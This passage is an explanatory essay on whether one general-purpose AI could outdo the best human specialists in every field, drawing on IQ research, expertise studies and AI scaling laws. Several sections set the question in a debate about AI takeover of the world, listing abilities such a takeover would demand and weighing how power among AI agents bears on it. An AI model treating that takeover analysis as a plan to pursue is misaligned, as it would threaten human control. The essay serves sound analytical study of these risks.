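# Could general-purpose AI surpass the best human specialists in every field? The argument from human IQ and the evidence

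## The question and the argument behind it

General-purpose AI usually means systems trained on broad data that people can use for many kinds of work without rebuilding them for each one, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Specialised AI is built or tuned for a single task or field. Stockfish, for example, plays chess, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Specialised machines have beaten the best humans at particular tasks for decades. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But people disagree sharply about whether one general-purpose system could do the same in law, mathematics, engineering and almost everything else.

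Part of the disagreement comes from a comparison with humans. No person is the best in the world at many fields at once, even with a high IQ. (IQ is a score on a set of mental tests that psychologists use to estimate general mental ability. It is scaled to a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.) Some people infer that no single AI will be the best at everything either. Others answer that enlarging an AI is unlike raising a person's IQ, and that an unspecialised system could eventually overtake every specialist. Judging between these views requires knowing what enlarging an AI involves.

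### How developers train and scale a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, the function assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers start with random parameters and run the model over text from books, websites and computer code. At each step a training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes an error from it, the loss:

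loss = −log p(actual next token)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Afterwards, developers train the model further on narrower material, such as example answers, human ratings of its replies, and problems with solutions that a computer can check.

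That later training matters for the comparison with people. "General-purpose" describes the range of things a system can do, not how much training it had in each. A company that wants its model to write good software will train it on a great deal of software, and it can do the same for law or medicine without starting a new model each time.

Scaling means raising a system's ability by increasing its parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers compare the resulting systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. A high score does not show that a system has beaten human specialists unless specialists have attempted the same tasks under comparable conditions.

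### The argument from IQ

The argument is part of a wider debate about whether an AI could take control of the world from humanity. *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (Grilo, 2024) collects essays by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who thinks this is unlikely. One of titotal's reasons is that an AI will have mental flaws, as people and complex programs do, and may be brilliant in some areas and foolish in others.

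An obvious reply is that developers will train AI systems in the abilities that taking control would demand. These include strategic planning, influencing people, controlling physical systems, cybersecurity, research into powerful new technologies, engineering, running large organisations, and communicating with humans and other AIs. Developers don't need sinister motives to do this, since anyone who wanted an AI to manage a multinational company would want it to have most of these abilities.

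The argument from IQ answers that reply. Human beings train in all eight abilities too, and no human being is near the best in every one of them, so why expect it of a single AI? Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. In humans, a higher IQ goes with better performance on a wide variety of tasks. In AI systems, more parameters, data and computation have the same effect.
2. AI systems tend to share an underlying architecture, much as humans share a biology.
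3. Humans with higher IQs do better across the board and still specialise, so that the person with the highest IQ is not better than everybody else at everything.
4. By analogy, AI systems will do better across the board as developers scale them up and will still specialise, so that the largest system will not be better than all the others at everything.

Arithmetic shows why the third step looks so secure. A modest standard would be performing better than 99.9% of the workers in a field. If the eight abilities were statistically independent, the chance that a given person met this standard in all of them would be 0.001 to the eighth power, or one in 10²⁴, and the world has fewer than 10¹⁰ people. The true chance is much higher because the abilities are surely not independent. Someone good at planning, for example, is more likely than average to be good at running an organisation. But the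 chance cannot exceed one in a thousand, and it would reach that figure only if the same people came top in every ability. The question is therefore how strongly these abilities are correlated, in people and in machines.

Both sides can accept the first step, that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, improved on GPT-3 at nearly everything that GPT-3 did imperfectly and GPT-4 could do at all. They disagree about what this improvement resembles. A defender of the argument can compare it to a child growing up, since children get better at nearly everything but still specialise as adults.

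The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. The analogy with human IQ supports a conclusion about AI only if the same cause applies to both, and the four steps never state why the person with the highest IQ falls short in most fields. One possible reason is that mastering a field takes years of practice, so people have time to master only one or two. A system that can train on the records of every field at once may escape that limit. Another possible reason is that the skills conflict, so that excelling at one makes an agent worse at another. A machine could face the same trade-off, which would make the fourth step stronger. The shared architecture in the second step does not settle which explanation is right. It makes it likely that AI systems will resemble one another, but similar systems could still all be better than any human.

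### Two conclusions from one argument

People use these steps to reject two different claims, often without noticing the difference. *The claim about humans* is that a single general-purpose AI will outdo the best human specialists in virtually every field. *The claim about all agents* is the stronger claim that a single general-purpose AI will outdo every human and every other AI system, including specialised ones.

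Let s(a, f) be how well agent a performs in field f. The claim about humans is that there is a single general-purpose system G such that, for virtually every field f, s(G, f) > s(h, f) for every human h. The claim about all agents replaces "every human h" with "every other agent a, human or machine". It implies the claim about humans, because humans are among the agents, but the reverse does not hold. For example, suppose the best human has a chess rating of 2,850, a general-purpose AI 3,000 and a chess engine 3,600, and that in every other field the general-purpose AI also ranks above the best human but below a specialized system. The general-purpose AI then outperforms every human in every field but is not the best agent in any of them.

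People often confuse both with a looser claim, that for every field *some* AI will beat the best human. Thousands of separate programs, each useless outside its own field, could make that claim true. That would change a great deal about human work without producing a single system that outdoes specialists in every field.

The third step of the argument from IQ compares the person with the highest IQ to other people. The matching conclusion compares the largest AI to other AIs, so it bears on the claim about all agents. It does not bear in the same way on the claim about humans, which compares a machine with members of a different group. Differences in ability come from scale and algorithms among AIs, and from whatever IQ measures among people. An ordinary adult reads, calculates and runs better than every five-year-old in the world, even those with a marked gift for one of the three, because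 the gap between the groups is larger than the spread among the children. Whether AI systems will open such a gap over human specialists is a question of fact, and nothing in the four steps rules it out.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and still consistently think that one future AI may well become better than every human at every task, even though the top performer in each field will be a specialised AI. The concession may matter little if the worry is about control. But Grilo, who shares much of titotal's scepticism, thinks the risk of a takeover depends more on differences in power between agents than on how powerful any of them is in absolute terms, and expects a takeover by a few agents to remain very difficult as long as power is not highly concentrated. On this view, a general-purpose AI that far surpassed humans would still have to contend with other AI systems, many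 of them better than it at particular things.

Grilo's remark, a short comment on one of titotal's essays, does not cover the case where an agent that is second best at all eight abilities prevails over eight agents that are each best at one. This could happen if combining abilities quickly is worth more than a small lead in any of them. It also matters who controls the specialised systems and whether those systems would side with humans. So the claim about all agents may be stronger than control of the world would require. For other purposes, the claim about humans is clearly the relevant one. An employer choosing between a person and a machine needs to know whether the machine does the job better than the person, and a third program that does it better still would only strengthen the case against hiring the person.

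### What it takes to surpass a specialist

Neither claim has a definite meaning unless it is clear which humans are meant. In a profession of a million people, a thousand would still be at least as good as a system that is better than 99.9% of workers. The claim about humans sets a higher bar, the specialists who are among the best in the world in their field. It also concerns individuals, so a system could outperform each specialist at a research institute or law firm and still do worse than the institution as a whole.

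The claim also needs a defined range of tasks. The list of eight abilities included controlling physical systems, and a system that only reads and writes text may be very bad at parts of this, so many definitions cover only cognitive tasks. Even within intellectual work, a field includes more than the tasks that researchers can easily score. Mathematicians prove theorems, but they also decide which theorems are worth proving, and a benchmark of problems with known answers covers only the proving. "Virtually every field" also allows for a few exceptions, and whether the claim holds can depend on how many exceptions count as a few.

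Comparisons between specialists and AI systems also depend on tools and time. A specialist may have a month, colleagues and a library, while an AI system in a test may have an hour and a web browser, or a thousand attempts of which the testers count only the best. The software around a model, called its harness or scaffold, supplies the tools and can change the score. MIT FutureTech's *Just a Wrapper?* compares scaffolds that developers designed for a particular benchmark with generalist ones. Models attempted CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research, under a scaffold of each type. In the generalist scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code, including searching the internet. A general-purpose model inside a benchmark-specific scaffold is a partly specialised system, though MIT FutureTech also notes that many of these "specialist"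 scaffolds are quite general in design.

Tools raise a harder problem for the claim about all agents. A general-purpose AI that can call on Stockfish will play chess exactly as well as Stockfish, not better, and it is unclear whether the combination counts as one AI or two. In an essay that Grilo lists as useful, titotal argues that advanced AI may turn out to be many specialised modules stitched together. Developers already wrap AI models in ordinary code, and titotal argues that in the near term they can get more impressive results by joining specialised modules than by forcing one model to do everything. The trend could continue, because developers can fit each module's design, goals and data to its own sub-field. The resulting system could be described either as a general-purpose AI that outdoes every specialist or as a win for specialisation. The argument from IQ doesn't settle which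 description is right, because people can't install another person's skill as a component.

### Neighbouring definitions

"Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are looser terms, and much of the confusion about timing and danger comes from using them to mean the claims above. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) argues that AGI is an overused term that bundles together several desirable properties, and questions whether generality is desirable in a machine at all. Whether people should build a general-purpose system is a separate question from whether such a system could surpass every specialist.

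One precise definition of AGI, which appeared on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts an AI as AGI if it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A system could meet that standard by working as well as an ordinary competent employee in each of those jobs, without matching the top specialists, and it could fail completely at the other 10%. How much more it would have to improve to surpass the best specialists in every field depends on how far apart competent and outstanding people are on whatever scale the AI is improving along.

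In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a higher standard than surpassing the best human specialists in every field, which a system could do by small margins. Bostrom compares it only with humans, so a superintelligence in his sense could still lose to a chess engine at chess.

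The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, uses the milestone closest to the claim that AI could surpass the best human specialists in every field. Its milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI only has to match the experts, but this makes little difference in practice, since a system that matches the best people in nearly every field is unlikely to stop improving at exactly that point. The restriction to cognitive tasks matters more, because a system could reach the milestone without being able to repair a pipe or perform an operation, and both plumbing and surgery have top specialists.

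## Why a high IQ does not make one person the best at everything

There are two reasons why the cleverest person is not the best at everything. One is statistical and concerns what an IQ score summarises. The other is that becoming an expert takes years, and nobody has enough years to do it in eight fields.

### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship. Spearman found a correlation of 0.83 between Classics and French, 0.64 between English and mathematics, and 0.40 between music and the ability to tell pitches apart. All fifteen correlations among his six measures were positive. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in nearly every set of mental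 tests.

Spearman proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or *g*, lay behind the pattern. In his model a person's score on test *i* is

score_i = λ_i · g + s_i

Here λ_i is the test's loading, which is how strongly the score depends on *g*, and s_i is an ability specific to that test and unrelated to *g* or to the other specific abilities. If scores and *g* are measured in standard deviations from the average, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data. For Spearman's pupils, classics has a loading of 0.958 and French 0.882. Their product is 0.84, close to the correlation of 0.83 he observed. For mathematics (0.750) and music (0.646), the product is 0.48 and the observed correlation is 0.51.

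Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences between people on that test that *g* accounts for. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this share is usually 40–60% across a whole set of tests, and also finds a general factor in the benchmark scores of AI models. So even on mental tests, which psychologists designed to measure this kind of ability, *g* does not explain about half of the variation.

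That half is enough to keep the person with the highest IQ from being the best at everything. On a test with a loading of 0.7, people with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above average, will on average score 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and their individual scores will vary around that level because their specific abilities differ. Only about 8% of them will be in the top 0.1% on the test. Many of the other top places go to people with a lower IQ and an unusually strong specific ability, because far more people have an IQ of 130 than an IQ of 145.

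### A cause or a summary

A factor that reproduces the correlations need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts temperature, which makes the readings of several thermometers rise and fall together, with an economic index, which summarises numbers that move together but doesn't cause them. Spearman thought *g* was like temperature and described it as a kind of mental energy. Van der Maas and colleagues mainly object that after a century of research psychologists still don't agree on what *g* is. Candidates include brain size, working memory and the speed at which the brain processes information.

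The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations between mental tests could arise without any general ability. He proposed that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are a thousand independent processes and each test draws on a random half. Two tests will then correlate at about 0.5, though nobody has a general ability that helps with everything. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended *g*, replied that some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. These findings don't fit easily with Thomson's account, though van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how robust they are.

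Van der Maas's alternative, called mutualism, adapts equations that ecologists use for species that help one another to grow. Each ability x_i develops according to

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term is ordinary growth at rate a_i towards a ceiling K_i, which depends on genes and environment. The second is the help that ability *i* gets from the others, with M_ij as the strength of the help from ability *j*. Learning more words, for example, can help a child to reason, and better reasoning can help the child to learn words. The ceilings are uncorrelated, so no child starts with an advantage in everything, but the adult abilities still correlate positively because each strong ability has helped the others along. When all the interactions are equally strong, the model predicts exactly the same pattern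 of scores as a single general factor with equal loadings, so in that case researchers couldn't tell the two apart from test scores. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that *g* is already stable at the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to predict that the correlations should build up during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his premise is wrong.

This dispute matters little to the argument from IQ, because Spearman, Thomson and van der Maas all have to account for the same correlations, and those correlations leave plenty of room for a person to be strong in one thing and ordinary in another. They disagree about what it would mean to raise someone's general ability. A single change could lift every skill at once if *g* is a cause, but if it is an index, there is no single quantity to change.

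### How well IQ predicts performance at work

Skill at a job is more relevant to the argument than skill at tests. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which means that ability accounts for about 26% of the variation in performance between workers. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31, or about 10% of the variation.

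Most of the disagreement is about how to correct the raw data. Richardson and Norgate (2015) report in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* that hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between IQ and job performance, and that Schmidt and Hunter's corrections doubled them. There were good reasons to correct the data. Supervisors judge performance inconsistently, which hides part of any real relationship. Employers may also hire only applicants with high scores, and because those scores are so similar, IQ appears to matter less among staff than it would across all applicants, a problem called range restriction.

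Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the mistake in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Researchers could usually measure range restriction only in studies that tested applicants and followed up those who were hired, where the restriction can be severe. They then applied the same large correction to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had almost never hired those people based on the test being studied. These studies had little restriction to correct for, so the correction inflated the result.

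The estimate from newer data is even lower. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.22 after corrections. This means that cognitive ability accounts for about 5% of the differences in job performance between workers.

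Other psychologists think these figures are too low, partly because of how researchers measure performance. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point to a large US Army project in which mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with a measure based on supervisors' and colleagues' ratings. It correlated at 0.65 with soldiering proficiency, which combined ratings with tests of knowledge and hands-on performance. If ratings are poor measures of skill, studies that use them will understate the importance of IQ. But some of the 0.65 may come from being good at tests, since proficiency was partly measured with a knowledge test. The debate continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, have restated the case for using these tests in hiring.

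The 2023 review by Sackett and colleagues also found that two job-specific measures predicted performance better than general mental ability did. Structured interviews, in which employers ask every candidate the same job-related questions, had a correlation of 0.42 with performance, and tests of job knowledge had a correlation of 0.40. What candidates already know about a job is therefore a better guide to how well they will do it than their IQ is.

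### People at the very top of the ability range

These correlations come from ordinary workers, and IQ might matter either more or less among the exceptionally able. The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. It includes more than 5,000 people in five groups, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. For four of the groups, researchers gave the SAT, a test for students finishing high school, to children of about 12, because an ordinary test would have been too easy to distinguish the most able children from other able children.

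High scorers went on to achieve far more than most people. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, followed 320 people who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning, and found that they pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, studied 259 equally able people from a separate talent search at Duke University. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population, and 9% held patents, compared with about 1%. Even within the top 1%, people in the top quarter accomplish more than those in the bottom quarter, so there doesn't seem to be a level of IQ above which extra IQ stops mattering.

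Even so, 63% of Makel's group had no doctorate, and only 7.5% had university tenure. Having one-in-ten-thousand ability at age 12 makes a distinguished career much more likely, but it doesn't make someone one of the best in the world at anything, let alone at several things.

The same research also shows that the fields able people go into are related to their tilt, which is their maths score minus their verbal score. Kato and Scherbaum (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, give the example of one person who scores 800 in maths and 600 in verbal, and another who scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200 towards maths, but their levels of ability are very different. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, tracked 2,409 people in the top 1% for more than 25 years.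 Level of ability helped to predict how much they accomplished, and tilt predicted the field. People who tilted towards maths were more likely to get a patent or a science post, and those who tilted towards words were more likely to publish a novel or teach in the humanities. Tilt is unrelated to *g*, according to Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, so an IQ score does not measure it.

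Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed the group of 320 to the age of 38. Even on the weaker of their two scores, 94% of them were in the top 1% of the population. They could have been good at either kind of work, but they still tended to specialise in the one they were relatively better at. Interests probably played a part too.

### Limited years and growing fields

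The psychologist Anders Ericsson gave the best-known account of why expertise is narrow. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violinists at a West Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone. The best had done about 7,400 hours by the age of 18, compared with about 3,400 for students training to be music teachers. Ericsson argued that long, deliberate practice explains most of what people attribute to talent.

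His critics think he greatly overstated the role of practice. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the available studies in 2014 and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport. In the professions the figure was under 1%, though hours of practice are much harder to count for a lawyer than for a violinist. The critics argue that practice is not the main reason some experts are better than others. They don't claim that anyone becomes an expert without it, and the explanation of specialisation depends only on practice being necessary.

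Time also limits how many fields one person can master. If reaching the top of a field takes 10,000 hours, a round figure that certainly varies between fields, then at 20 hours a week one field would take nearly ten years and eight would take about 77. Some of the learning might carry over between fields, but van der Maas and colleagues note that such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities. Someone who divides their time between eight fields also competes in each with people who may be just as able and who work only on that field.

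As a field accumulates discoveries, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it, an effect the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. They can study for longer, or learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest. In 2009, Jones found in a large set of patent records that inventors were getting older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. If he is right, it gets harder with each generation for one person to lead in several fields.

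Good data on people who are eminent in several fields are scarce. Nobel Prizes give a crude count, which misses people who were outstanding in fields without a prize, and committees may hesitate to honour someone twice. Even so, of the nearly one thousand people who won one up to 2025, only two won in different categories. Marie Curie won in physics and chemistry, both for work on radioactivity, and Linus Pauling won in chemistry and then in peace, for his campaign against nuclear weapons tests, so neither is a clear case of mastering two unrelated disciplines.

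### The chance of leading in eight fields

A simple model shows how the chance of being in the top 0.1% in all eight abilities climbs from 10⁻²⁴, for independent skills, to 10⁻³, for perfectly correlated ones. Treat skill in each field as a sum of a shared factor and a field-specific part, as Spearman did with school subjects:

skill_i = √r · G + √(1−r) · e_i

G and each e_i are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so any two skills correlate at r. A person is in the top 0.1% in a field when their skill there is above 3.09.

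For someone with a known value of G, the only uncertainty left is in the eight independent field-specific parts, so the chances in the eight fields can be multiplied together. Averaging over everyone's values of G gives

P = ∫ φ(G) · [1 − Φ((3.09 − √r · G) / √(1−r))]⁸ dG

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is the proportion of people below a given value. Working out the integral numerically gives these results:

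| Correlation between fields (r) | Chance for one person | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.05 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.3 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,400 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 8 million |

So the chance is astronomically low if r is 0.1 or less. If r is 0.3, about three people alive should be in the top 0.1% in all eight fields. The most likely candidates are about 5.2 standard deviations above average on the shared factor, as are roughly one in ten million people, or 800 worldwide. Each of them has a 39% chance of reaching the top 0.1% in any given field, but only about a one in 2,000 chance of reaching it in all eight.

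The answer therefore depends heavily on r. Mental tests would suggest about 0.5, because r in this model is the share of each skill that the shared factor accounts for, and *g* accounts for 40–60% of differences in test scores. Performance at work suggests a much lower value. If IQ correlates with success in each of two jobs at ρ, and nothing else links them, then success in one job correlates with success in the other at ρ². Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 gives 0.26, the 2022 estimate of 0.31 gives 0.10, and the 0.22 from this century's data gives 0.05. Other shared traits would raise these figures a little. Conscientiousness correlates with performance at 0.21 in Sackett and colleagues' 2023 review, and would add about 0.04 if it is unrelated to IQ. The main evidence for a higher r is the army's proficiency measure, whose correlation of 0.65 gives 0.42.

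The correlation between expert achievements in different fields is probably near the lower end, at 0.1 to 0.3, and perhaps below it. The calculation from job performance assumes each person could train fully for every job at once. But the years a surgeon spends on surgery leave less time for law, which lowers the correlation and could make it negative. The three people at r = 0.3 are better understood as having the aptitude to excel in all eight fields than as having done so.

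The table also sets an easy standard, because it compares each person with everybody alive. Most people have never studied law or run an organisation, so a competent lawyer outdoes 99.9% of the world at law. Outdoing 99.9% of lawyers is much harder, because they are all trained and many chose law because they were good at that sort of work. In a profession of a million people, only a thousand outdo 99.9% of their colleagues. If nobody outside the profession is as good as those thousand, they are the top one in eight million of the world's population, which is 5.2 standard deviations above average, not 3.1. With this threshold in all eight fields and r still at 0.3, the chance falls from 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 6 × 10⁻²¹. The exact figure is unreliable, because nobody has checked that human skills follow a normal distribution so far from the average. The calculation also applies only to agents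 whose skills centre on the human average, and an AI's skills need not.

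## Why scaling an AI differs from raising a person's IQ

The argument from IQ works only if scaling up an AI resembles raising a person's IQ, so that the AI improves in every field but specialists still do best in their own. The two changes differ enormously in size, and probably in kind as well. People also specialise because they have limited years in which to learn, and time limits a machine much less.

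### What varies between people and between AI systems

People differ within a narrow biological range. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that 94 Danish adults had between 14.7 billion and 32.0 billion neurons in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, a ratio of 2.2. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, describes three sets of counts, and in each the highest was at least twice the lowest.

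Brain size explains little of the difference in IQ between people. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation, or 14% using the method that gave the highest correlation (0.37). *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) estimates that genes account for about half of the variation across all ages, and 70% or slightly more in some samples of adults, but nobody can yet explain how the genes produce the differences.

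One person also cannot learn from vastly more material than another. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times as much text.

Computation has grown faster still. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 68 times as many. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5.0 × 10²⁶, or 24 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training computation for leading language models at five times a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this with more and better chips and longer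 training runs. They also keep improving the algorithms, so that the same number of operations achieves more.

### Millidge's puzzle

The AI researcher Beren Millidge noticed that what we know about scaling in machines fits badly with what we see in people, and set out the problem in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022). In machines, a model's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) falls along a smooth curve as the model grows:

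loss ∝ N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters and α is a small positive number. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.076 in 2020, for language models with plenty of training data. Doubling the parameters then lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Later studies revised these estimates but still found diminishing returns.

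People's intellectual abilities differ far more than they would if brains followed a similar law. Under such a law, the person with the most neurons should have a loss only about 6% lower than the person with the fewest, and people should perform almost alike. Millidge observes that people three standard deviations below the average IQ struggle with simple intellectual tasks, and he credits people three standard deviations above it with the vast majority of intellectual advances.

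The puzzle depends on brains following something like the scaling laws of machines, and one commenter on the post said there was no good reason to think they do. Millidge relied on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's comparisons of neuron numbers across species. Those comparisons concern differences like that between a monkey and a human, so they may be weak evidence about the difference between two humans.

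Millidge offers four explanations, and they have different consequences for the argument from IQ.

**The loss may hide large differences in skill.** People's tasks, unlike their loss, are open to view, and a tiny improvement in loss might bring many new tasks within reach. Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, later proposed a mechanism that would have this effect. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, and that the network learns the most frequently useful chunks first. If the kth chunk comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), a model that has learned the first n chunks still has a loss from all the others:

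remaining loss ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^−(1+α) ≈ n^(−α) / α

With α at 0.076, doubling the number of chunks in a model lowers its loss by only 5%. So a person with twice the neurons might have twice the skills, and raising IQ could be the same kind of change as scaling an AI. But this would do little to support the argument from IQ, because if a twofold difference in size separates a dull person from a brilliant one, a thousandfold difference should put a machine far outside the range of human variation.

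**The differences between people may be small.** We focus on tasks that some people can do and others can't, such as proving a theorem, and ignore those that nearly everybody can do, such as recognising a face, or that nobody can do. A commenter added that small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in results. Ability may follow a normal distribution while discoveries or earnings have a heavy tail, in which a few people achieve many times the average. Millidge thinks this is only part of the explanation, because being able to advance technology is an objectively large difference. If the differences between people are small relative to the full range of ability, a steadily improving system would pass an ordinary adult and the best specialist in quick succession.

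**Differences in IQ may come from faults in the brain rather than its size.** People carry varying numbers of slightly harmful mutations, which might make the brain's signals noisier. Noise would disrupt long chains of reasoning more than it disrupts recognising an object, and it would also explain why people with higher IQs react faster. In that case, a person with a high IQ has a brain of ordinary size with fewer faults. A commenter compared the differences between brains to training the same AI model repeatedly with every setting slightly altered, on chips that sometimes multiply wrongly. Developers can change a model's size and leave the rest alone, but people's brains never differ in size alone. This explanation weakens the argument from IQ the most, because specialisation among people with more or fewer faults doesn't show what happens when a system grows. It also implies that a fault-free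 machine with the capacity of a human brain could outperform every human who has ever lived.

**Some brains may have better designs.** People with high IQs might get more from each neuron, as a better algorithm gets more from each unit of computation. Millidge doubted this at first because differences in design should show up in brain scans and produce distinct types of people instead of a smooth bell curve. A commenter then suggested that genes might adjust continuous settings, such as how quickly connections between neurons change, and he accepted this as more likely than his own version. If so, a higher IQ would correspond to a better algorithm. Developers improve algorithms as well as scale, so the analogy with IQ partly holds, but it gives no reason why a better algorithm would have to be narrow.

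In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Millidge guesses that the explanation combines the hidden differences in skill with the mutations, plus a little of our habit of noticing only the tasks that some people do better than others. He called the post a quick note on something that confused him.

Another reply would help the argument from IQ more than any of the four. It holds that general intelligence is mostly a collection of specialised circuits, perhaps with a small common core for things like memory and abstraction, and that people differ at chess or mathematics because they have developed different circuits. A larger system would then need separate machinery for each field. Millidge disagreed, pointing out that one large network with one general training method can learn many tasks, and that people master chess and mathematics although evolution gave them no special equipment for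 either. This shows that one method can produce many skills, but not that those skills can be combined without trade-offs.

### Why specialisation binds people more tightly

A doctor who wants to become a lawyer needs several more years of training. An AI developer can put legal and medical texts into the same training run. The run needs more computation, but thousands of chips process different texts at the same time, so adding a field doesn't necessarily add months. The calculation that a person would need 77 years to master eight fields therefore doesn't directly apply to a machine.

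People's interests also narrow what they learn. One commenter on Millidge's post argued that interests largely decide what a person learns from, and described an eight-year-old who interrupted a dinner conversation about paint colours to announce a discovery about exponents. Millidge replied that aptitude can be separated from interest. That may be true, but a child like that will still end up knowing far more mathematics than law. A language model's developers choose its training data, so a lack of interest doesn't keep it from learning law.

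Skills are also far easier to copy between machines than between people. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a second copy has every skill of the first. Each new surgeon has to go through medical school, and there is more to learn as the field grows. A commenter used this to argue that AI would escape the diminishing returns that researchers face at the frontier of their fields. An AI can know more fields than any person and carry ideas from one to another. Many copies can look for new ideas at once, and developers can add the copies' discoveries to one of them and then duplicate it.

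If a thousand copies of an AI have each learned something different, duplicating one of them leaves out what the other 999 learned. To combine these findings, developers would have to train a single model on all of them, which uses computation and may disturb what the model already knew.

Parallel copies and high speed also help less when part of the work can't go faster. Another commenter suggested that a human-level AI running 1,000 times faster than a person could deliver the theoretical research of the year 3000 within a year. Millidge answered with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

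1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up 90% of a research project's time and experiments take the other 10%, making the thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project only about 9.9 times faster, because the experiments take as long as before. The commenter restricted the claim to theory and to work that needs little computing, where the bottleneck would be smaller.

Specialised AI systems can share most of these advantages. A chess engine is as easy to copy as a language model, and thousands of copies can run in parallel. Ease of copying is therefore a much better reason to think a general-purpose AI could surpass every human specialist than to think it could surpass every other AI. A general-purpose system's advantage over a specialised one is that it may be able to combine knowledge from many fields.

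### What still limits a machine

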